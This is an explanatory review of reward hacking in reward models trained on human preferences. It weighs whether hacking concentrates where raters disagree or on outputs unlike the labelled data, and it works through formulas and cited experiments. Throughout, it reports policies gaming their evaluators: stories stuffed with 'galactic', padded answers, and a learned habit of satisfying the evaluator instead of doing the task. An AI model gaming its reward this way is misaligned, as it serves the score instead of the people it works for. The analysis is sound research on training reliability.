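# Whether Reward Hacking Concentrates Where Human Labels Conflict

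## Reward models, reward hacking and conflicting labels

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgments of which of two outputs is better. People often disagree in these judgments, and some researchers suspect that the score is least reliable and easiest to exploit where they do. Others look for the problem in outputs unlike any the raters saw, or in judgments on which the raters agreed but were wrong. The answer affects whether a developer should pay for more raters on disputed prompts, new labels for the newest outputs, or raters who know the subject better.

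Developers no longer rely only on reward models of this kind for training. For mathematics and code, they now mostly use verifiable rewards, such as checking the final answer or running the program's tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that human preferences remain valuable for open-ended tasks such as counselling and creative writing, which no program can check. The main alternative for these tasks is a rubric, a list of written criteria that an AI judge applies, but a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. People also tend to disagree on open-ended tasks. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues note that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model responses, even with a shared and calibrated rubric.

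### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions. They then show raters two outputs for the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use these comparisons to train the reward model, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, so that its outputs earn high scores.

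One of their examples asks who the president of South Africa is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater chose the second answer. The label records the choice but not the reason, and the two answers differ in accuracy, length and caution. The reward model needs many more comparisons to learn which of these differences led to the choice.

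Most such reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of outputs A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a margin of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a margin of 3 gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing the average of log logistic(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all labelled pairs.

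The formula uses only margins. Adding 10 to the score of every output for one prompt changes no probability, so comparing a score of 7 on one prompt with a score of 4 on another does not show which answer is better. The formula also has no separate term for disagreement. If four raters split two against two on a pair and developers train on all four labels, the best-fitting margin is zero, exactly as for a near tie, a pair of outputs that everyone finds about equally good. With three votes against one, the best-fitting margin is about 1.1. Developers often keep only the majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described as standard practice. The three-to-one pair then enters the data as if all four raters had agreed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, defends the Bradley-Terry model because it yields a simple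 training objective, and does not claim that the model captures every source of variation in people's preferences.

### Optimizing against the score

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy produces n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. A larger n means stronger optimization, since the highest of 500 scores is usually much further above a typical score than the highest of five. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran this procedure on school mathematics problems. The reward model's score was the proxy reward, the quantity being optimized, and a correct final answer was the gold reward, the better measure of quality used to check it. As n grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On harder reasoning tasks,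 it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. Both the policy and the reward model were small, so the size of the fall may not carry over to larger systems.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. In group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm, the policy writes a group of outputs for each prompt. Training then makes the outputs that score above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely. Developers usually add a charge for drifting away from the starting point, and the quantity to maximize becomes

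average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference is normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference would seldom write. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a penalty, a policy may move far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. It is less clear how well the penalty prevents this. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image generators the penalty slowed the growth of reward, but that runs with and without it showed much the same hacking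 at the same reward.

### What counts as reward hacking

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to write stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward score kept climbing, and by the end of 200 training steps almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. In a separate run on counselling conversations, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. Scores on outside benchmarks first rose and then fell, from a peak of 58.9 to an average of 56.0 late in training for the stories, and from 3.69 to 3.39 for the counselling. Over-optimization is the stage in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls.

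Scoring each output separately misses faults that consist of repetition across prompts. There is nothing wrong with one story about a galaxy, and few raters would mark down a single reply for opening with "Okay", but both are faults when a model keeps producing them for different prompts.

Researchers define reward hacking differently. Baldo and colleagues identify it by a benchmark score that falls while the reward score keeps rising. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a stricter definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the base policy's. The first condition excludes proxies that were never any good, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second also excludes a policy that has declined from its best point but still beats the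 base policy. This is reasonable for judging a whole training run but poor for finding where hacking happens, because a policy can improve on most prompts and do badly on a few while its average never drops below the baseline. The broader definition, a rise in proxy reward without a matching rise in quality, is more useful for that purpose.

### Why raters conflict

Label conflict means that different raters give opposing judgments of the same pair of outputs. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in more than 30 percent of the examples in two datasets. These disagreements have at least three causes.

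Some labels are careless or mistaken. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between a rater's reported label and real judgment, and lists inattention, fatigue, lack of expertise and ambiguous instructions among its causes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, add random labeling by crowd workers to these causes. Such noise occurs fairly often. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

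Other conflicts are differences of taste. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one system answered a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift with 356 words of considerations, and another answered with 53. Raters could disagree about which response is better without having misread anything.

A third group of conflicts comes from ambiguous prompts. In one response to another of their prompts, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", the system described itself as a robust database. In another, it printed a command line and waited for input. Both are valid readings of the request, and a rater's choice depends on which one they had in mind.

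Each source of conflict needs a different remedy. Adding raters corrects for carelessness because random errors cancel out. It does not resolve differences of taste, since a thousand raters may well split in the same proportion as ten. The average then describes a user who may not exist, which is the main objection in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026). If the prompt is ambiguous, the remedy is to ask a clarifying question. Careless labels also give the reward model false information, whereas labels that differ because of taste accurately record that people disagree.

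Legitimate variation and labeling errors are difficult to tell apart in practice. *VariErr NLI* (2024), in which annotators checked their own and each other's labels, found that legitimate variation frequently conceals errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) statistically separates the variation in labels into item difficulty, annotators' lasting stances and relations between particular annotators. In its case study, stable tendencies of individual annotators and consistent alignments among them accounted for more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. One case study cannot establish the proportions for preference data in general, but it shows that a high conflict rate does not by itself mean the labels are bad.

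### Prompts, pairs and outputs

Much of the argument about where hacking happens depends on whether "input" means a prompt, a pair of outputs or a single output. Raters disagree about pairs, so a prompt counts as contested when its pairs show much disagreement on average. The policy, however, receives reward for single outputs, most of which are new and have never been compared with anything by a rater.

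Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of benchmark pairs that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during training the model scores only the training prompts and the current policy's outputs. If these differ much from the benchmark, the measured accuracy may mislead.

An off-distribution output is unlike the outputs in the reward model's training data, and a policy can easily produce one in response to a contested prompt. In the necklace example, raters disagreed over a long answer and a short one. Suppose that heavy optimization leads the policy to answer with forty headed sections and a closing appeal to the user's good taste, something no rater saw. If the score for this answer is far too high, the error involves both a contested prompt and an off-distribution output. The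 disagreement among raters may have left the reward model without a firm estimate of how length affects quality, or the model may be extrapolating where it has no data. The competing views are therefore not strictly exclusive, and a finding that hacking occurs on contested prompts would not show that the conflict caused it.

### Measuring concentration

The word "concentrates" calls for a number. Take a set of prompts and two policies, one from before optimization and one from after. For each prompt, the proxy gain is the later policy's mean reward-model score minus the earlier policy's. The gold gain is the same difference in gold reward. Because the two rewards come in different units, divide each gain by the typical spread of that reward among the earlier policy's outputs to the same prompt, pooled over all prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues standardize against a base policy in a similar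 way, and Yu and colleagues do so on a separate set of responses. For each prompt,

gap = standardized proxy gain − standardized gold gain.

Taking differences within a prompt also removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves in its scores.

The next step is to rank the prompts by label conflict, for instance by the average share of raters who voted with the minority on each prompt's pairs. If conflict made no difference, the most contested fifth of the prompts would account for about 20 percent of the total gap. Dividing the actual share by 20 percent gives a concentration ratio. If 1,000 prompts have a total gap of 400 units and the most contested 200 prompts account for half of it, the ratio is 2.5. The average gap on those 200 prompts is then 1.0, four times the average of 0.25 on the other 800.

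The measure's shares become meaningless when gold gains exceed proxy gains on many prompts, because the negative gaps cancel positive ones. A gap also doesn't always mean that quality fell. If proxy and gold reward correlate at 0.6 among ordinary outputs, then in the simplest linear case a proxy gain of one standard deviation brings a gold gain of 0.6 standard deviations. The proxy's inaccuracy alone produces a gap of 0.4, even though the outputs have improved. It therefore helps to report separately how far gold reward fell.

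Two confounds could produce a high ratio even if conflict had no effect. The first is difficulty. Pan and colleagues observe that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. On hard prompts, the policy may also have little room for real improvement, and the reward model may be least reliable. A fair test would compare contested and uncontested prompts of similar difficulty.

The gold score may also be unreliable on contested prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even where people were divided. If such a judge supplies the gold reward and favours short answers, a policy that moves towards long ones will show a large gap on the necklace question, even though half the public may prefer the longer answers. Using several human raters per output and recording how they split would reduce this risk, but at considerable cost.

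### Three views

One view is that policies exploit contested labels. Gârbacea says directly that averaging over inconsistent judgments leaves artifacts in the reward model, which the policy then exploits. Yu and colleagues hold that policies exploit unfamiliar outputs, because strong optimization selects untypical responses from outside the reward model's training data, whose high scores rest on spurious correlations. A third view is that policies exploit shared rater error, a mistaken judgment that most raters make in the same direction. On this view, the reward model has accurately learned to reward the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

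*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes optimization as both pushing policies into regions that the evaluator's data barely covered and targeting features, such as an authoritative tone, that consistently won human approval.

The views imply different concentration ratios. If contested labels are the main cause of reward hacking, the ratio should be well above 1, even after adjusting for difficulty. If unfamiliar outputs are the main cause, it should be near 1, unless contested prompts also happen to draw the most unfamiliar outputs. Shared errors don't make labels conflict, so they should push the ratio to 1 or below, provided the gold reward comes from someone who doesn't make the same errors.

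## The view that policies exploit contested labels

Gârbacea writes that "averaging over inconsistent signals creates spurious correlations/artifacts that models learn to exploit", as part of an argument for training language models on individual preferences instead of pooled ones. A reward model is already uncertain about outputs far from its training data. Gârbacea argues that pooling adds to this uncertainty because the model has to fit raters who contradict each other and cannot distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones.

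Gârbacea reports no experiment and gives no citation for the quoted sentence. For the step from uncertainty to reward hacking, Gârbacea cites the survey by Wang and colleagues, which supports it only in part. The survey attributes hacking to the compression of varied human values into one number. But it names two targets for optimization, thinly covered outputs and features that consistently won approval, and neither requires raters to conflict.

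The claim that a reward model cannot distinguish unanimous pairs from split ones holds only when developers keep just the winning label for each pair, because training on every vote gives unanimous and split pairs different margins.

Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea grants that the theorem does not transfer directly to reward models, and even if it did, it would show only that no pooled score is neutral between people. In Gârbacea's example, 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful caveats. A policy trained on their pooled labels becomes direct and serves the minority badly, but it has not hacked the reward model, since most raters wanted directness.

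Pooling can also remove errors. An appendix to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares two ways of learning from the same labels on K responses. One estimates the preference for each pair separately, while the other fits a single score to each response, using all K − 1 comparisons that involve it. The upper bound on the errors is larger for the separate estimates by a factor of order √K, or roughly 4 for 16 responses. The calculation assumes that a single score per response can represent the preferences, and it pools across pairs of responses, not across raters with different tastes. Gârbacea's argument could therefore still hold, but the harm would have to come from differences between raters rather than from pooling itself.

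### Noise that depends on the prompt

Pan and colleagues treat conflict mainly as error. They give each labelled output x a probability ρ(x) that its label is wrong, and they hold that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. The expected training loss for that output is

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the true label + ρ(x) × loss against wrong labels.

They conclude that where ρ(x) is high, wrong labels dominate training and the reward model memorizes them, leaving blind spots that the policy can exploit. But with only two possible labels, the wrong ones outweigh the right ones only when ρ(x) exceeds one half. When ρ(x) is 0.3, the best-fitting model still gives the right label a probability of 70 percent. Moderate noise therefore narrows the gap between scores without reversing their order, unless the model is flexible enough to memorize individual mistakes.

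Pan and colleagues' figures show that noise varies widely between datasets. Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, flagged 1.4 percent of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.6 percent in HelpSteer, but 39 percent in HH-RLHF and 48 percent in SHP. They reported these rates for whole datasets and did not compare ambiguous prompts with clear ones, so they have not shown that ambiguity and noise are linked, though the link is plausible.

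Their experiments don't test the link either. They flipped between 5 and 20 percent of the training labels, at rates that depended on whether the true label was positive or negative, not on the prompt. Their method, SelectiveRM, discards labels that contradict those of similar examples. It cut the reward model's mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. They also used reward models trained on the safety dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, its safety score was 0.745 with SelectiveRM and 0.727 with ordinary reward modeling.

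Pan and colleagues attribute the lower score to reward hacking. But a more accurate reward model would help a policy even without reward hacking, and they stopped training after 20 steps to prevent over-optimization. They report neither a curve of proxy against gold reward nor separate results for ambiguous prompts.

Random label errors seem to make hacking worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hacking under best-of-n selection sometimes appeared with clean labels and was more pronounced with 25 percent label noise. However, this noise was random and not aimed at ambiguous prompts.

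The two accounts also treat the same label in opposite ways. If most raters prefer long answers to a certain kind of question and one prefers a short answer, SelectiveRM will tend to discard that rater's label as noise, whereas Gârbacea would keep it as the record of a real preference.

Singha (2026) makes the boldest claim about where reward hacking occurs, writing in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that existing methods do not stop agents from "over-optimizing in precisely the regions where both sources of uncertainty are highest". The two sources are variation among annotators and disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates. Singha links annotator variation to reward error by assuming that the expected error stays below some bound that rises with both kinds of uncertainty.

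Singha's experiments use small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with three synthetic annotators that give noisy estimates of the reward. In a 10-by-10 grid, an agent that discounted uncertain rewards entered trap squares 274 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard agent. Its average reward also fell from 166 to 1.2. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, so the agent may often have failed to reach it. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiments can't show whether people disagree most where a reward is wrong.

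### From a split vote to a hacked output

None of these works traces the whole process from conflicting labels to a hacked output. The full argument is that labels on contested prompts carry little information about quality, so incidental features such as length or hedging determine much of the score, and optimization amplifies those features.

How much information a contested label carries depends on why the raters disagree. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability parameter β for each rater:

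P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B)).

A rater's reliability is measured by β, and a rater with β = 0 chooses at random. If p is the probability that the rater prefers the first of two responses, one label provides β² p(1 − p) of statistical information about the margin between them. Near a tie, p(1 − p) is close to its maximum of one quarter, so if a rater's reliability is halved, developers need four times as many labels for the same precision. Liu and colleagues note that a rater may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Labels would then be least informative on the prompts that confuse people, as the view that policies exploit contested labels requires.

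Reliable raters may also split when two outputs are nearly tied. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest when the vote is even, so their split is good evidence that the outputs are about equally good. Conflict therefore deprives a reward model of much less information about quality when the outputs are close than when raters are careless or confused. Comparing the model's accuracy on split and agreed pairs tests this step, provided the comparison accounts for near ties being harder to rank.

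Noisy labels increase the influence of an incidental feature such as length only if they lean towards it, either by chance in a small sample or because raters who see no difference in quality choose the longer answer. Random flips shrink the learned effects of length and quality alike. If raters choose the answer that is 100 words longer in 60 percent of near ties, a reward model fitted to those pairs learns a margin of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, for 100 extra words. If that bonus grows linearly, 1,000 extra words add about 4 points, more than the roughly 3 points that correspond to a 95 percent preference.

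Wang and colleagues call verbosity and similar traits "survivor features" because they survive the compression of many criteria into one score. A policy can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues observed decisive scores on pairs that split raters. This is consistent with such features determining the score when raters disagree, but training on majority votes could also produce decisive scores. Varying the amount of conflict in the training labels while holding the prompts fixed would give more direct evidence. The length example also overlaps with shared rater error, because if 95 percent of raters defaulted to judging by length, their labels would hardly conflict.

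The last step in this view is the claim that optimization leads policies to amplify features that divide raters. An experiment with discretized rewards, which take only a few values, is relevant because rounding can erase the small score differences that a policy would otherwise exploit. If the claim is correct, people should also tend to disagree about the finished outputs, and penalizing outputs that raters dispute should reduce hacking.

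### Selection among near ties

Optimization selects for a reward model's errors even when the model is right on average. Liu and colleagues explain that the error that matters is the one on the output that optimization selects. For best-of-n selection, a short calculation shows how this error depends on how close the candidates are.

Let the true quality of the n candidates for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation t. The reward model's score for each candidate is its quality plus an independent error, also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The scores then have standard deviation √(t² + s²). The highest of them has an expected value of E_n √(t² + s²), where E_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for n = 16. Error accounts for a fraction s²/(t² + s²) of the variance in scores, and with normal distributions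 it accounts for the same fraction of any particular score on average. Multiplying the two expressions gives

winner's expected error = E_n s² / √(t² + s²).

By the same reasoning, the winner's expected quality is E_n t² / √(t² + s²). The best candidate's expected quality is E_n t, and the loss is the difference between the two. With 16 candidates and s = 0.3, the rounded values are as follows.

| Spread of true quality (t) | Error in the winner's score | Winner's quality | Best candidate's quality | Loss |
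|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.152 | 1.692 | 1.766 | 0.074 |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.530 | 0.155 |
| 0.05 | 0.523 | 0.015 | 0.088 | 0.074 |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but its errors inflate the winning score about two and a half times as much at t = 0.3 as at t = 1. If the error comes entirely from a bonus for length, and length is unrelated to quality, the winner is about 0.5 standard deviations longer than the average candidate at t = 1 and about 1.25 at t = 0.3. A feature like length can therefore decide much of the outcome among similar answers, even if it hardly matters among clearly different ones.

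This effect can produce a high concentration ratio even if conflicting labels do no damage. Suppose t is 0.3 for one fifth of the prompts and 1 for the rest, and raters split most often on that fifth. Under best-of-16 selection with s = 0.3 throughout, the near-tie prompts account for about 59 percent of the total standardized gap, a ratio of almost 3. A high ratio could therefore reflect only how close the outputs are. To show that conflict had harmed the reward model, a researcher would also have to find larger errors on contested prompts than on uncontested prompts with equally close candidates. If conflict doubled s to 0.6 on the near-tie prompts, the error in the winning score would rise from 0.375 to about 0.95.

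In this calculation, the winner's expected quality always rises with n because E_n does, so independent normal errors inflate scores but never make quality fall as n grows. Yu and colleagues saw accuracy fall as n grew, which requires another kind of error, such as very large errors on a few bad outputs. Near ties can explain why a score overstates an improvement, but they can't explain over-optimization on their own.

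### What a wrong choice costs

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that choosing wrongly between near ties does little harm. The loss in the table roughly doubles, from about 0.07 at t = 1 to 0.16 at t = 0.3, but it can never exceed E_n t, the amount that a random choice would lose. With 16 candidates and s = 0.3, the loss peaks at about 0.16 when t is near 0.24, then shrinks towards zero as the candidates become more alike. At t = 0.05, the loss is the same as at t = 1, although the error in the winning score is more than three times as large. On this argument, reward scores are most inflated on contested prompts, but the inflation does the least harm there.

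The objection is strongest when everyone finds the outputs about equally good. It is weaker when tastes differ, because t then describes an average over people. If each person in Gârbacea's example loses one unit of satisfaction on receiving the style they dislike, the direct answer beats the careful one by only 0.2 units on average. That looks like a near tie, but the 40 percent of users who dislike the direct answer lose a full unit whenever they receive it.

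Defenders of the contested-label view have a further reply that applies even to true near ties. A mistaken choice in best-of-n selection affects one answer, whereas reinforcement learning changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt. A policy may learn from questions like the one about gold and silver necklaces that long lists of considerations score well. This habit does little harm on such questions, but it does much more when someone asks which number to call in an emergency.

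Group relative policy optimization, a common training algorithm, may strengthen this effect. In its usual form, it divides each output's distance from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation, so small score differences on a near-tie prompt change the policy about as much as large differences elsewhere. If the error in the scores has a standard deviation of s = 0.3, it makes up half of the score variance when the true scores have a standard deviation of t = 0.3, but only 8 percent when t = 1.

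Some evidence suggests that such habits spread. Wang and colleagues conclude from recent experiments that reward hacks generalize across tasks, and that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a model a more general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. The "galactic" stories in Baldo and colleagues' run are another habit that spread across prompts. Neither finding shows that the habit came from labels on which raters disagreed.

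A habit also does not have to spread to other prompts. A policy can learn to write at length only where length raises the reward, and if the reward model gives long answers to simple questions lower scores, training on those questions will discourage long answers there. The habit is most likely to spread when the reward model has learned to score long answers higher on all prompts, or when the policy is given kinds of prompts that were missing from its training.

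The reply also changes what the view predicts. If a policy learns a habit on contested prompts, but the habit lowers quality mainly on prompts where people would agree that the answer is bad, ranking prompts by label conflict could yield a concentration ratio near 1 even though contested labels caused the hacking. An experiment could detect this by removing or relabelling the contested pairs, retraining the reward model and the policy, and checking whether quality improves on the uncontested prompts.

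## The view that policies exploit outputs unlike any labelled data

A policy can hack a reward model whose training labels don't conflict. Training on comparisons constrains the scores of outputs that resemble the compared ones. Scores for other outputs depend on how the network extrapolates, and some will be far too high. Because optimization searches for high scores, it tends to find these overscored outputs. Yu and colleagues explain the fall in accuracy under best-of-n selection this way.

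### What comparisons leave undetermined

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked out this argument for a linear reward in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Each output has numerical features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features would be the activations of the last hidden layer, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Training estimates the weights from the labelled pairs, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two outputs' features. Comparisons therefore give no information about the weight of a feature that is the same in both outputs of every pair.

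Let Σ be the average of x xᵀ over the n labelled pairs. This matrix records how much the compared outputs differed in each direction of feature space. If e is the vector of errors in the estimated weights and the pairs vary at least a little in every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ

√(eᵀ Σ e) ≤ (C / γ) √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant. The left side counts an error only to the extent that the compared outputs varied in its direction. Suppose the squared difference between paired outputs averages v along one of the main directions of Σ. The error in that direction can be as large as the right side divided by √v. If v is a hundredth as large, the possible error is ten times as large. If v is zero, the labels set no limit at all.

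Only γ depends on how raters vote. It equals p(1 − p) for a pair with an extreme margin, where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first output. The bound loosens when some votes are almost certain, but not when near ties split the raters. However, Zhu and colleagues assume that all raters share one true reward and differ only through the randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula.

For an example with one feature that never varied, suppose that every labelled answer had exactly one heading. Let the score be

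score = a × (useful facts) + b × (extra headings),

with true weights a = 1 and b = −0.5. The number of extra headings is zero in every labelled answer, so all values of b fit the recorded choices equally well, and a million more labels of the same kind would not help. If training happened to start with b = 0.1, the comparisons would never change it. A policy that adds 40 headings then raises its score by 4 points while true quality falls by 20. The wrong weight does no harm as long as the policy also keeps to one heading, because it then adds nothing to any score.

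Developers can push such weights towards zero by penalizing large weights in training. With b = 0, the policy would have no reason to add headings. This remedy fails when two features always change together. Suppose that each extra fact in the labelled answers came with 50 extra words. The choices then determine only the sum of the weight on a fact and the weight on 50 words. If the true weights are 1 and 0, a penalty on squared weights favours 0.5 and 0.5, which fit the labels just as well. A policy can then score 10 points with 1,000 words of padding, the same as for ten real facts at their usual length. The labelled data contained no such padding, because answers with the same number of facts never differed in length.

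A policy can also combine many small errors. Suppose the labels leave 100 directions undetermined, and the fitted weights in them have a typical size of 0.1. A random step of length 1 through these directions changes the score by about 0.1, up or down. The step of that length that raises the score most raises it by about 0.1 × √100 = 1. If quality doesn't depend on these directions, all of that gain is error.

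Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four outputs in which, for any number of labels n, a policy that picks the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average. A policy that first subtracts a penalty for poor coverage loses an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee requires the comparisons to cover what the best policy would write, but not everything a policy could write. The theory keeps the features fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network, so its bounds are a poor guide to the size of errors in real reward models.

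### Low training error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) showed that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one reason to doubt the usual accuracy tests for reward models.

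Training error is an average, so it can hide rare mistakes. Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad, the reward model overrates it by 10 points, and all other outputs correctly score 0. The mean error is 0.001, and only about one test pair in 5,000 contains the bad output. Best-of-512 selection would still return it about 5 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning can make it far more common. The policy that best trades average score against the KL penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

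reference probability × exp(score / λ).

The share of bad outputs rises from 0.01 percent to 1.5 percent with λ = 2, and to 69 percent with λ = 1. A suitable penalty can thus limit the error's effect, but developers would have to know the size of the error to choose λ. If the reward model overrated the output by 20 points, the share would reach 69 percent even with λ = 2.

Large errors on a few bad outputs can therefore cause the fall in quality that Yu and colleagues saw. The argument doesn't show that such errors are common, or that missing data cause them. A careless label could also cause a large error, especially if it is the only label on that kind of output.

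### Over-optimization without disagreement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that over-optimization does not require raters who disagree. They used GPT-3 models, now long superseded, and replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Gold reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward kept rising.

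Two formulas described the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Then

best-of-n selection: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

α determines the early gain in gold reward, and β determines the later decline. Under best-of-n selection, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak, where the divergence is d² = 4, corresponds to choosing from about 150 outputs. Halving β doubles the peak gold reward and moves the peak to d = 4, which requires choosing from about 24 million outputs. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

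Larger datasets also brought higher gold reward and less over-optimization for proxies with 12 million parameters, although the trend was less regular than the one for model size. Proxies of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels improved the results substantially, but making four passes over the same labels was no better than one pass.

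Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs outside the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. They link α to the milder effect of random noise in the scores. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the shape of the curves and did not measure how far the harmful outputs lay from the labelled ones.

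This explanation implies that fresh labels should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add β d log k to the final gold reward. They assume that the coefficients stay constant between rounds and that distances add. They leave the experiment to future work.

The gold model never contradicts itself, so conflicting labels cannot have caused the over-optimization in these runs. The runs don't measure how much conflict would add, but later experiments with noisy labels address this. These runs also don't rule out a special role for near ties, because the gold model labelled pairs with almost equal scores as decisively as any others. The setup cannot test for errors that raters share, because the gold model's judgments are correct by definition.

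*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments served as the gold reward, and the formula from reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

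*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rubric rewards. In a run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These figures come from test questions outside the training set, where the damage was largest. They only partly support the view because they involve unfamiliar prompts as well as unfamiliar outputs.

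### Reward models that diverge after the policy shifts

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied the problem with human preference data on tasks that included summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. At each of three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task at each size.

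On held-out comparisons, the 25 models performed almost identically. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 percent for summaries and 69.2 percent for replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 outputs, their highest-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. The other models also gave a model's top output a much lower score than that model did. Neither result is conclusive, because several of the 16 outputs may be nearly tied, and selecting the top output inflates its score even on familiar data.

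Eisenstein and colleagues then tracked agreement during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. Part of the fall may have come from the summaries growing more alike, which makes them harder to rank. But the greater divergence between pretraining seeds suggests that each network extrapolated differently. All 25 models had learned from the same preference data, so their disagreement does not measure disagreement among raters.

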